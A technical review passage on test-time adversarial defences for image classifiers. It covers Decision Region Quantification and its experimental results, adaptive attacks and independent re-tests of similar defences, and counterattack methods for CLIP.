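The corridor probably represents a real error better than the bowl does. When the bound guarantees a change of label, class 0 lies entirely within ε/2 of the input and class 1 surrounds it, so the wrong region is isolated. Yet the experiments of Swaminathan and Akgün suggest that misclassified photographs, at least unaltered ones, do not usually lie in isolated regions. They chose the four images for each loop by the classifier's own label, right or wrong. One of their six classifiers was a ResNet-50, and networks of this type mislabel roughly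 a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, so many of its loops probably included a misclassified photograph. Each side of a loop was a path between two of these images along which the label did not change at any point tested. In 61 of the 6,000 cases they had to substitute images or repeat a run that had produced no output, which is too few to affect this conclusion.

A two-dimensional slice of a decision region can also show separate pieces that are connected in the full space, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*.

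If a corridor of the wrong label widens within the search radius, exploration can follow it to the wider part. It then finds a strong, stable point for the wrong label, and DRQ may choose that label. DRQ's success therefore depends on what else lies within the search radius, which a theory of isolated dips doesn't cover.

### Small regions that are correct

DRQ cannot distinguish a spurious dip from a small region with the right label. The function 0.48 + 0.12t² does not show whether the true label at t = 0 is 0 or 1, so DRQ could correct an error or introduce one when it changes the prediction from 0 to 1. It could introduce an error for an unusual breed of dog, for example, if the classifier learned to recognise the breed from a few training images and gives nearby inputs a more common label.

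Whether DRQ helps on average therefore depends on whether errors lie in less stable regions than correct predictions do. Li and colleagues provide some indirect support for this assumption. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with various settings, drew straight lines between pairs of training images and counted the separate stretches over which the predicted label stayed the same. Networks with more stretches had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 within each of three architectures. This suggests that networks with more fragmented decision regions generalise less well, but it compares whole networks, so it cannot show whether the prediction in a particular small region is wrong.

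### The cost in gradient steps

With 20 steps each for exploration and quantification, DRQ needs 40 gradient steps per label, or 400 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 40,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An ordinary prediction needs one forward pass. By a common rule of thumb, a gradient step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so DRQ takes roughly 1,200 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction with ten classes and 120,000 times as much with 1,000. With ten classes, this is close to the computation needed for Cao and Gong's vote, which used 1,000 forward passes.

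Calibration adds relatively little computation because it runs once per input rather than once per label. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN often came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 queries and rarely needed more than 100 steps. Even 100 steps would increase computation by only a quarter for ten classes. However, reaching a high confidence threshold may take longer than reaching the boundary.

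The searches for different labels are independent, so a graphics card with enough memory can run them at the same time, but the 40 steps for each label still have to run one after another.

For ImageNet, Schwinn and colleagues applied DRQ only to the ten labels with the highest scores, which brings the computation back down to 400 steps. This shortcut is reasonable under natural shift if the right label is usually among the top ten, but it is unsafe against an attacker, who could push the right label out of the top ten so that DRQ never considers it. A defence against attacks would have to search all 1,000 labels, and they left ImageNet out of their attack tests because of the computation required.

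## Decision Region Quantification: what the experiments found

In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, DRQ raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by up to 2 points on corrupted images, by 7 to 18 points on rotated images and by 3 to 8 points under attack. Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the tests on natural shift. The results under attack are less certain because no outside researcher appears to have published an attack designed to defeat DRQ.

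### Networks and test images

Schwinn and colleagues took already trained classifiers from RobustBench and other researchers' code and compared DRQ with ordinary prediction on the same network. The tables below name each adversarially trained network after the first author of the paper that introduced it (Wong, Gowal or Rice). The networks labelled "augmented" were trained on images altered with AugMix and DeepAugment, without adversarial training. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a second network.

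To save computation, Schwinn and colleagues used only the highest corruption severity, with 1,000 images for each of 15 corruptions, or about 15,000 test images per network. On ImageNet, DRQ searched only the ten most likely labels. They also rotated images by a random angle of up to 20 degrees in either direction, and shifted them by up to 4 pixels on the CIFAR datasets and up to 20 on ImageNet. They ran DRQ with both L-infinity and L2 searches.

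The experiments did not compare DRQ with other prediction-time methods. The stated reason is that those methods have different requirements and handle only one kind of shift. The results therefore can't show whether a method that needs less computation, such as averaging predictions over altered copies of the image, would have done as well.

### Corrupted images, unusual photographs and renditions

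The table shows accuracy in percent, with the norm used in adversarial training in brackets.

| Test set | Network | Ordinary prediction | DRQ, L-infinity | DRQ, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wong (L-infinity) | 66.41 | 68.44 | 67.32 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Gowal (L-infinity) | 72.58 | 73.12 | 73.03 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Rice (L2) | 71.96 | 70.08 | 73.20 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Augmented | 81.33 | 81.61 | 81.88 |
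| CIFAR-100-C | Rice (L-infinity) | 35.09 | 36.12 | 35.68 |
| ImageNet-C | Wong (L-infinity) | 22.82 | 23.25 | 22.93 |
| ImageNet-C | Augmented | 56.86 | 56.48 | 57.48 |
| ImageNet-A | Wong (L-infinity) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-A | Augmented | 3.76 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Wong (L-infinity) | 31.4 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet-R | Augmented | 46.8 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest gain on corrupted images was 2.03 points, for the Wong network on CIFAR-10-C, and it removed only about 6% of that network's errors. The Gowal network gained 0.54 points, or about 80 more correct predictions out of 15,000. Schwinn and colleagues do not report how many predictions DRQ corrected and how many it made wrong, which we would need to know to judge whether that gain is more than chance.

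The consistency of the results is better evidence of a real effect than any single gain. When its norm matched the training norm, DRQ raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks in all seven comparisons in this table and in all ten on rotated and translated images.

DRQ lowered accuracy in three of the table's 22 comparisons, all with L-infinity searches. One involved the Rice network, which had L2 adversarial training, and the other two involved augmented networks. Someone using DRQ has to choose the norm in advance. Matching the training norm is a reasonable rule for adversarially trained networks. For other networks, the evidence for preferring L2 comes from these same test results and covers only two networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet.

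The choice of network affected accuracy much more than DRQ did. On CIFAR-10-C, the augmented network reached 81.33% with ordinary prediction, while the best adversarially trained network reached only 73.20% with DRQ. A user who cares only about corrupted images would therefore do better to use the augmented network than to add DRQ to an adversarially trained one.

DRQ also improved accuracy when combined with a denoiser. Schwinn and colleagues trained a 17-layer network to remove random noise from CIFAR-10 images and placed it in front of the Wong network. The denoiser alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 66.41% to 67.98%, and adding DRQ raised it to 70.74%. The denoiser needs training data, so the combination loses one of DRQ's advantages.

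### Rotations and translations

The gains on rotated images were much larger. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy with ordinary prediction, DRQ in L-infinity and DRQ in L2.

| Dataset | Network | Rotations | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wong (L-infinity) | 43.74 / 61.31 / 52.72 | 59.08 / 61.23 / 61.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal (L-infinity) | 51.93 / 64.56 / 58.01 | 78.16 / 78.46 / 78.51 |
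| CIFAR-10 | Rice (L2) | 43.49 / 60.03 / 56.20 | 63.96 / 66.26 / 65.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmented | 74.93 / 74.00 / 87.66 | 92.08 / 91.65 / 92.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rice (L-infinity) | 33.73 / 41.25 / 39.16 | 45.07 / 45.35 / 44.87 |
| ImageNet | Wong (L-infinity) | 21.83 / 28.80 / 23.02 | 42.51 / 42.80 / 42.97 |
| ImageNet | Augmented | 53.59 / 54.03 / 56.73 | 70.83 / 70.21 / 71.54 |

Schwinn and colleagues do not explain why DRQ helps so much more with rotation than with other changes. The number of errors rotation leaves to correct does not fully explain the difference, because DRQ also recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy. On the Wong CIFAR-10 network, rotation lowered accuracy by 40 points and DRQ recovered 44% of the loss. Translation lowered accuracy by 24 points and DRQ recovered 9% of the loss. For corruption, it recovered 12%.

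DRQ probably does not correct rotated images by undoing the rotation. Its L-infinity search can change each pixel value by at most 24 of 255 brightness steps, while rotation often changes pixels near an edge by far more. The method must instead rely on differences between the labels' decision regions around the rotated image, but the experiments do not show why those differences are more useful after rotation than after a small translation.

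It is also hard to explain why, for the augmented CIFAR-10 network, the L2 version raised accuracy on rotated images by nearly 13 points but the L-infinity version lowered it by almost one. An independent repeat of the rotation test would be especially valuable, because DRQ's largest gains came from that test and nobody has confirmed them.

### Clean images and ordinarily trained networks

DRQ changed clean accuracy by less than one point on every network in the main comparison. The largest loss was on the Wong CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy fell from 83.34% to 82.44% with the L-infinity search. Accuracy on both ImageNet networks changed by at most 0.1 points. With L2 searches, accuracy rose slightly on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks.

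DRQ made no considerable difference to networks trained with neither adversarial examples nor extra augmentation, so it is not a substitute for robust training.

### Accuracy under attack

Schwinn and colleagues measured robust accuracy with attacks from AutoAttack and two of their own, counting a prediction as wrong if any attack succeeded. They did not attack the ImageNet networks.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary prediction | DRQ, L-infinity | DRQ, L2 |
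|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wong (L-infinity) | 43.37% | 48.52% | 43.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal (L-infinity) | 61.51% | 64.41% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rice (L2) | 66.77% | 75.16% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmented | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rice (L-infinity) | 19.01% | 24.19% | 17.79% |

The L-infinity version improved accuracy under attack for every adversarially trained network, including the Rice CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with L2 attacks. On that network, it gave the best result under attack but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.88 points. The L2 version raised the same network's accuracy by 5.88 points under attack and 1.24 points on corrupted images.

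The augmented network shows how misleading a standard attack can be. With DRQ, its accuracy was 84.49% against FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but fell to zero against the attacks designed with DRQ in mind.

### The two adaptive attacks

An attacker who wants to fool DRQ has to find an image near the original that lies in a stable region of the wrong label. Schwinn and colleagues built two attacks to do this. Both run PGD for 100 steps and average several gradients at each step, so the final image stays misclassified under further small changes:

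- **The noise attack** adds ten random perturbations to the current image at each step and averages the resulting gradients. It resembles OptMargin, the attack that defeated Cao and Gong's vote.
- **The nested attack** uses four perturbations per step and finds each one with a seven-step PGD attack. This is closer to the worst-case search in DRQ's quantification step, but needs about three times as many gradient computations as the noise attack.

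The next table gives results for the Wong CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Ordinary prediction | DRQ, L-infinity | DRQ, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 44.35% | 71.43% | 70.19% |
| Square Attack | 51.22% | 72.28% | 70.00% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes, cross-entropy loss | 45.83% | 58.97% | 49.93% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes, logit-gap loss | 47.05% | 62.27% | 51.64% |
| Noise attack | 46.77% | 52.62% | 48.68% |
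| Nested attack | 53.59% | 53.73% | 54.05% |
| All attacks combined | 43.37% | 48.52% | 43.39% |

(A further L2 version of PGD was weaker against ordinary prediction than any attack listed here.)

DRQ's advantage over ordinary prediction shrinks as the attacks become better suited to DRQ. It gains 27 points against FAB in the L-infinity version, about 6 against the noise attack, and almost nothing against the nested attack. The nested attack comparison is not quite fair to DRQ, since that attack is relatively weak against ordinary prediction. The combined result, in which DRQ gains 5.15 points, is fairer because it uses every attack on both methods.

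The combined result also suggests that the attacks on DRQ could have been stronger. For ordinary prediction, the best single attack came within one point of all the attacks together, so the others found few new errors. For DRQ in L-infinity, the combination was about four points stronger than the best single attack. Each attack had missed many errors that another attack found, and the combination may well have missed some too. For the L2 version, the combination removed nearly all of the gain, which fell from almost two points under the noise attack alone to 0.02 points.

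### Attacking the whole procedure

The adaptive attacks follow gradients of the underlying network, not of DRQ itself. Schwinn and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack that computes gradients through every search step in DRQ. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, which blocks this calculation, so they used the gradient itself and report that this did not affect DRQ's performance. They also skipped calibration and used a preset radius.

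With the same number of attack steps, Schwinn and colleagues' end-to-end attack had a success rate only 0.11 points higher than their adaptive attack's. With the same amount of computation, it was considerably weaker. They found that its gradients vanished or exploded because the chain of calculations was so long. Poor gradients may explain the attack's modest result, so that result is weak evidence that DRQ is robust. The researchers also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, on the whole procedure, but it was no more effective.

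Three other checks gave no sign that DRQ's robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients. Accuracy fell to zero when the perturbation budget reached 32/255, as it should when an attacker can make very large changes. Testing 1,000 random perturbations per image lowered accuracy only marginally. Robust accuracy fell from 48.52% to 48.01% when the number of attack steps was doubled, and to 47.93% when it was quadrupled. The attacks were therefore close to the lowest accuracy they could reach, but a different attack could reach a lower one.

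Schwinn and colleagues do not report trying one obvious attack. An attacker could run DRQ forwards, compute the gradient at the point where its search ends, and apply that gradient to the original image as if DRQ had not moved it. The same shortcut works against the rounding defence, and it avoids the long chain of gradients through DRQ's search. Each attack step would require a full run of DRQ, so the attack would take a lot of compute but would be feasible on a sample of images.

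The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which came out a month after DRQ, could help show whether such an attack is strong enough. The test would need changes because a planted example that fools the network may not fool DRQ, which is meant to remove small regions of the wrong label. Even a strong attack could then fail the test because there was no adversarial example to find.

### Replacing the searches with random noise

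Schwinn and colleagues tested whether DRQ needs both of its optimised searches by replacing each one with random noise. For quantification, they tried 20 random perturbations and kept the one with the lowest confidence. The table shows how the accuracy of the Wong CIFAR-10 network changed relative to ordinary prediction.

| Exploration | Quantification | CIFAR-10-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
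| Random | Random | −0.10 | −0.75 |
| PGD | Random | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| Random | PGD | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| PGD | PGD | +2.03 | +5.85 |

On this network, DRQ needs both searches, since replacing either one turned the gain into a small loss. Random steps rarely cross a nearby boundary in high dimensions, so with random exploration DRQ would often find no competing label and keep the original prediction. Many more random samples might work better, since the experiment used only 20, compared with 1,000 in Cao and Gong's vote.

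Accuracy also rose when Schwinn and colleagues replaced ordinary PGD in the exploration step with their stronger noise attack. On the Wong network, robust accuracy went from 48.52% to 49.56% and clean accuracy from 82.44% to 83.01%. The noise attack averages ten gradients per step. If it did so during exploration too, DRQ would take more than five times as much computation for about one more point of robust accuracy.

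For images that only DRQ classified correctly, Schwinn and colleagues also compared the direction of the attacker's change with the direction from the attacked image to the final point of DRQ's search. They used cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The averages were negative or close to zero, and lowest for the noise attack. The researchers take this as a sign that DRQ removes the attacker's change. That is plausible where the value is clearly negative, but a value near zero means that DRQ moved the image mostly in directions unrelated to the attacker's change and still recovered the right label.

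### Figures that do not agree

The paper's text understates the largest improvement under attack. It gives 5.15 points, the gain for the Wong network, but the results table shows gains of 8.39 points for the Rice CIFAR-10 network and 5.18 points for the CIFAR-100 one.

The table for the experiment with random searches has a more important discrepancy. It labels a gain of 5.85 points as a worst-case result, but the gain under all attacks combined was 5.15. The gain against the noise attack alone was 5.85, from 46.77% to 52.62%. The other numbers in that column probably also come from the noise attack, so they may not show how the random versions would do against all attacks combined.

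The clean accuracy of the Wong network with L-infinity DRQ is 82.44% in two tables and 81.16% in the table of individual attacks. Accuracy with ordinary prediction is 83.34% in all three, so the difference probably doesn't come from using different test images. DRQ therefore lowers clean accuracy by either 0.9 or 2.2 points. If the tables used different settings for DRQ, the higher clean accuracy and the robust accuracy may come from different versions of the method.

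The text also reports two cases in which DRQ did worse than ordinary prediction on corrupted images, unusual photographs and renditions, but the table shows three. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern, though the first three affect figures that other researchers are likely to quote.

How strong the results look also depends on the choice of network. Schwinn and colleagues used the Wong CIFAR-10 network to set DRQ's radius and number of steps, so the results for that network may be slightly too favourable. All five headline comparisons in their conference slides come from Wong networks. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate Gowal network gained less than the Wong network in every category, including corrupted images (0.54 points compared with 2.03) and images under attack (2.90 compared with 5.15).

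### An outside run of the code

In *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023) ran the official DRQ code on six adversarially trained networks to compare it with their own method. They used the full 10,000-image test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy with ordinary prediction and with DRQ, under attacks with the same budget as in training. The last column compares DRQ's running time with that of ordinary prediction.

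| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 (L2) | 90.83% / 88.79% | 69.24% / 77.56% | 160 times |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi (L2) | 91.79% / 90.99% | 78.80% / 84.12% | 117 times |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi (L-infinity) | 87.33% / 87.17% | 60.77% / 66.23% | 119 times |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal, larger version (L-infinity) | 91.09% / 90.77% | 65.88% / 71.00% | 290 times |
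| CIFAR-100 | Rebuffi (L-infinity) | 62.40% / 61.32% | 32.06% / 38.22% | 686 times |
| CIFAR-100 | Gowal, larger version (L-infinity) | 69.15% / 69.12% | 36.90% / 43.96% | 1,380 times |

DRQ raised robust accuracy by 5 to 8 points on all six networks. It also helped against types of attack not used in training. For example, the L2-trained ResNet-50's accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 rose from 29.04% to 45.37%. These results confirm that the code works on networks that Schwinn and colleagues did not test, and that clean accuracy usually falls only a little.

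Blau and colleagues' results do not confirm that DRQ is robust to an attacker who knows about it, because they ran AutoAttack on the ordinary network and then applied DRQ to the attacked images. This test is easier than Schwinn and colleagues' own because it omits the two adaptive attacks that were most effective against DRQ. The gains of 5 to 8 points therefore probably overestimate the improvement in robust accuracy.

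On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Blau and colleagues found that DRQ reduced clean accuracy from 95.26% to 10.95%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. In the original paper, Schwinn and colleagues had seen no considerable change on such networks. A likely explanation is that Blau and colleagues used the preset radius for adversarially trained networks instead of calibrating it. Within such a large radius, an ordinary network can probably reach high confidence in any label, which leaves little basis for choosing between labels. Blau and colleagues say only that they used the reported parameters, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, it makes sense to check the radius before adding DRQ to such a network.

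The running times come from one GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card processing one image at a time. With ten classes, computation increases roughly 1,200-fold, but running time increases less, probably because the card can run the searches for different labels at the same time. With 100 classes, running time still increased about 700-fold to 1,400-fold.

### Why there has been no adaptive re-test

The main review of defences like DRQ, by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, does not cover DRQ. It re-tests nine defences and was released in February 2022, about three months before the DRQ paper. RobustBench's rules also exclude DRQ. Some later comparisons have used defences from the same nine. For example, *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compares its method with three of them but not with DRQ.

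The size of DRQ's benefit under attack is therefore still uncertain. An attack that lowered robust accuracy by another 5.15 points on the Wong network, or 2.90 points on the Gowal network, would cancel the gain. A further drop is likely, because all nine defences in the earlier re-tests lost some of their reported robustness. The drop may be smaller for DRQ, because the DRQ paper already used adaptive attacks and reported the lower figures.

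The results on natural shift are less vulnerable to this problem because there is no attacker, but they still come from a single team. Schwinn and colleagues tested DRQ only on images and note that its performance on speech and text is unknown.

### A later method that compares distances

Blau and colleagues developed a method called TETRA that is closely related to DRQ. It also runs a targeted search for every label, but it chooses the label that requires the smallest change to the image instead of the one with the most stable region. For each label y, it looks for a change δ that minimises

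L(f(x + δ), y) + (γ/2) · ‖δ‖²

where L is the cross-entropy loss and γ sets the penalty for large changes. After 30 steps, TETRA compares the L2 lengths of the changes and returns the label with the shortest one. It needs no second search, which makes it faster than DRQ. On CIFAR-10, it took 23 to 127 times as long as ordinary prediction.

Blau and colleagues attribute TETRA's success to a property of adversarially trained networks. Changing an image to raise such a network's confidence in a label tends to add visible features of that class, such as a toucan's markings on another bird's wing. An image of a cat should therefore need much less change to become a more convincing cat than to become a horse. On an ordinarily trained network, TETRA's accuracy under attack was only about 1%. The same property may help explain why DRQ works best on adversarially trained networks, since its exploration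 step also follows the network's gradients.

TETRA had higher accuracy than DRQ in most of the attack tests but lost more clean accuracy. On the larger Gowal network for CIFAR-100, TETRA scored 44.66% under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and DRQ scored 43.96%, but TETRA's clean accuracy was 59.83% and DRQ's was 69.12%. Blau and colleagues tuned TETRA's step size and penalty for each network but used DRQ's published settings, so the comparison favours TETRA. Their attacks also targeted only the ordinary network, so TETRA's robust accuracy in these tests is as uncertain as DRQ's.

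For ImageNet, they used a faster version that searches only the 20 most likely labels, and built an attack to push the right label out of that group. On one adversarially trained network, the right label was among the top 20 for only about 60% of attacked images, which limits the accuracy of any method that searches only those labels. The attack lowered this share by 2.5 points more than ordinary PGD did. DRQ's ImageNet shortcut has the same weakness, and would exclude the right label more often because it searches only ten.

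*Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025) presents a later version of the method, renamed CODIP, which lets users choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining. It reports that accuracy under attack rises by up to 23 points on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100, 26 on ImageNet and 22 on a dataset of flower photographs.

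## Other defences that optimise at prediction time, and their re-tests

Several other defences change an input before classifying it, as DRQ does, but most run one search per input instead of two per label. When outside researchers attacked nine of these defences with full knowledge of how they worked, most of the reported gains in robust accuracy shrank or disappeared. Later re-tests of defences for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, had similar results.

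### Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense in 2021. Before classifying an input x, it looks for a small change δ that raises the cross-entropy loss for all K classes at once:

δ* = argmax { Σ_k L(f(x + δ), k) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 }

The search starts at a random point in the ball and runs PGD for 20 steps. The classifier then labels x + δ*.

According to Croce, Gowal and colleagues, the idea is that misclassified images have stronger gradients than correctly classified ones. On an attacked image, these gradients dominate the search and quickly lower the confidence in the wrong label. A correctly classified image should hardly change.

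The objective does not favour the right label. The sum of the losses is −log p_1 − … − log p_K, where p_k is the probability of class k. This sum is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so increasing it makes the probabilities more uneven. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets 0.5 for "dog", 0.4 for "cat" and 0.1 for "horse", which gives a sum of 3.9. Changing these to 0.3, 0.65 and 0.05 raises the sum to 4.6 and corrects the label. But the sum rises just as much if "dog" gets 0.65 and "cat" gets 0.3. Which change the search makes depends on how strongly each class's score responds to changes in the pixels.

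With only two classes, every small uphill step makes the current label more likely, so Hedge Defense can correct an error only if its random start or an unusually large step crosses the decision boundary.

### Anti-adversaries

Alfarra and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence that pushes the input deeper into the region of its predicted label. It takes the classifier's label ŷ = F(x) and uses two gradient steps to look for a nearby input x′ that minimises the loss L(f(x′), ŷ). They call the resulting change an anti-adversary because it does the opposite of an untargeted attack.

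The defence could stop an attack in progress. PGD has to lower the classifier's confidence in the right label step by step, but the defence raises it again each time the attacker runs the defended classifier. The defended classifier is then highly confident almost everywhere, so its loss is nearly flat and gives the attacker little information about where the decision boundary is.

The defence should not be able to undo an attack that has already succeeded. Once an image has crossed the boundary, ŷ is wrong, and the defence moves the image deeper into the wrong region. Raising the confidence in a label does not change the label, so the defended classifier has the same decision regions as the original. Croce and colleagues therefore conclude that any measured gain must come from obfuscated gradients. They occasionally saw labels change because of numerical errors, but this stopped when they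 made the defence's steps smaller.

### The re-test of nine defences

Croce and colleagues tested both methods and seven others, but not DRQ, on CIFAR-10. The table compares each defence's reported robust accuracy with the re-tested figure and with the accuracy of the same network without the defence (the static model). The perturbation budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, except for the defence that corrects hidden activations, where it is 2/255.

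| Defence | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 46 times | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Differential-equation layer | 2 times | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Correction of hidden activations | 59 times | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Purification by label consistency | 518 times | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
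| One-step learned purification | 4 times | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Purification with an attack detector | 40 times | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purification with a contrastive loss | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Denoising with a generative model | 176 times | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(For the correction of hidden activations, 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original test. The original paper reported about 50%.)

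Four of the defences, including Hedge Defense, made an already robust network slightly less robust. Denoising with a generative model gave the largest real gain, raising an undefended network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%. But adversarially trained networks achieve much higher robust accuracy with a single forward pass.

Wu and colleagues mainly tested Hedge Defense by attacking the static model and then applying the defence to the attacked images. They also tried an adaptive attack, but it did not account for the defence's random start. Wu and colleagues had not released their code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of the defence and attacked it directly. To save time, they built the attacks against a five-step version of the defence's search and tested them on the full 20-step version. They averaged gradients over four random starts and, when computing each gradient,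 treated the search as if it left its input unchanged.

The next table shows the results for 1,000 images on three adversarially trained networks, again named after first authors.

| Network | Static model | Hedge Defense, attacks made on the static model | Hedge Defense, strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

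The defence appeared to add 3 to 9 points when the attacker ignored it, but attacks that targeted it directly removed essentially all of this gain. Blau and colleagues' independent run of DRQ used the easier test, in which the attacker ignores the defence.

The 79.2% accuracy under attack reported for anti-adversaries came from a set of attacks that excluded those made on the static model, although Alfarra and colleagues had pointed out that such attacks easily get around the defence. Croce and colleagues re-tested the defence with RayS, which needs only the predicted labels and so isn't affected by inflated confidence. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. An attack made on the static model then lowered both figures to 63.7%.

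### Croce and colleagues' advice on evaluation

The first check is whether a defence beats its own static model under gradient-free attacks. This check would have exposed the problem with anti-adversaries without any knowledge of how the defence works.

Croce and colleagues also recommend testing the defended model on attacks made against the static model, but warn that AutoAttack's default output can make this test misleading. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails or when the classifier was already wrong. Against a robust static model, most of the images it returns are therefore clean. The differential-equation defence kept 60.9% accuracy in such a test. When Croce and colleagues instead used the images that came closest to fooling the static model, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

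They suggest several approximations for cases where gradients through the whole defence are unavailable or useless. In one, the attacker applies the gradient from the end of the search to the original input. Schwinn and colleagues do not report trying this shortcut on DRQ. A version of the shortcut reduced the accuracy of the hidden-activation defence from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger PGD variant reduced it to 5.6%. Another approximation averages the gradients at all the intermediate points of the search, and it reduced the accuracy of the label-consistency defence to 3.7%.

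Croce and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should do more damage than an ordinary one. In two of the nine original papers the adaptive attack did not, which suggested that it was poorly designed rather than that the defence was strong.

### How CLIP classifies images

Most recent work on prediction-time defences concerns CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has two networks, an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn an image and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a short text t_i for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings:

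s_i = f(x) · g(t_i) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t_i)‖)

CLIP predicts the class whose text is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. CLIP's decision regions therefore depend on the list of texts, and adding a class changes the regions of the others.

CLIP is very easy to attack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that ten steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of only 1/255 cut its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 61.5% to 2.7%. Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues CLIP's training on attacked images, raised accuracy under attack to between 20% and 29% but lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 21 points, which makes a defence that leaves the model unchanged attractive.

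### Test-time counterattacks

Xing and colleagues proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC), which change an image so that its embedding moves as far as possible from where it started:

δ = argmax { ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 }

TTC approximates this with a few steps of PGD and uses neither labels nor class texts. The idea is that an attack has pushed the embedding out of the right region, so moving it far from where the attack left it may bring it back. But the same move can make a correct prediction on a clean image wrong, so TTC first tests whether to make it.

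The test adds random noise n to the image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If τ is at least 0.2, TTC classifies the noisy image without a counterattack. If τ is lower, it treats the image as attacked and runs two steps of PGD. It then averages the initial perturbation and those from each step, with about 87% of the weight on the last one.

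TTC therefore treats unusual stability as a sign of an attack, while DRQ and the vote over a cube treat stability as a sign that a label is right. Xing and colleagues found that small amounts of noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images, and that only larger amounts moved them more. They call this "false stability" and attribute it to PGD following the directions to which the embedding is most sensitive and ending at a point where random noise has little effect. For Hedge Defense, Wu and colleagues had reported that small noise affected attacked images more than clean ones. Differences in the models and attacks may explain the disagreement, but it suggests that the noise test may not work in every setting.

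In the 16-dataset test, TTC raised accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Hedge Defense and anti-adversaries, adapted to CLIP, reached 13.8% and 12.0% under attack. For an attack budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps to five, and TTC reached 20.6%. A real defender would not know the attack budget, so they could not choose the number of steps this way.

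Clean accuracy fell only slightly on average, but on ImageNet it fell from 59.7% to 49.4%. Random noise alone reduced it only to 59.3%, so the counterattack caused almost all of the loss. The noise test must have flagged many clean photographs as attacked.

In these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that the user was running TTC. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack could bypass it. Later work found weaknesses even without an adaptive attack. *TTP* (2025) reports that the noise test is poor at detecting attacks and transfers poorly to other datasets and models, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that TTC's accuracy collapses under AutoAttack.

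### Counterattacks from several views

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tried to fix TTC's weakness under strong attacks with a method called MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack). It works in four steps:

1. Make a second view of the image by slightly rotating, shifting and resizing it, sometimes with added blur, noise or colour changes.
2. Run a four-step counterattack on each view, with a budget of 8/255.
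3. Apply another random alteration to each view and measure how far its embedding moves. The more it moves, the more of the counterattack MAC keeps.
4. Average the class similarities over the two views.

In step 3, a large movement counts as evidence of an attack, the opposite of TTC's noise test. Kim and Um found that this movement grew steadily with attack strength on all 20 of their datasets, while TTC's measurement rose and fell irregularly. Their weighting, which they describe as soft, is close to an on-off switch with their settings. A view whose embedding moves by 0.68 of its length gets 12% of the counterattack, and one that moves by 0.72 gets 88%.

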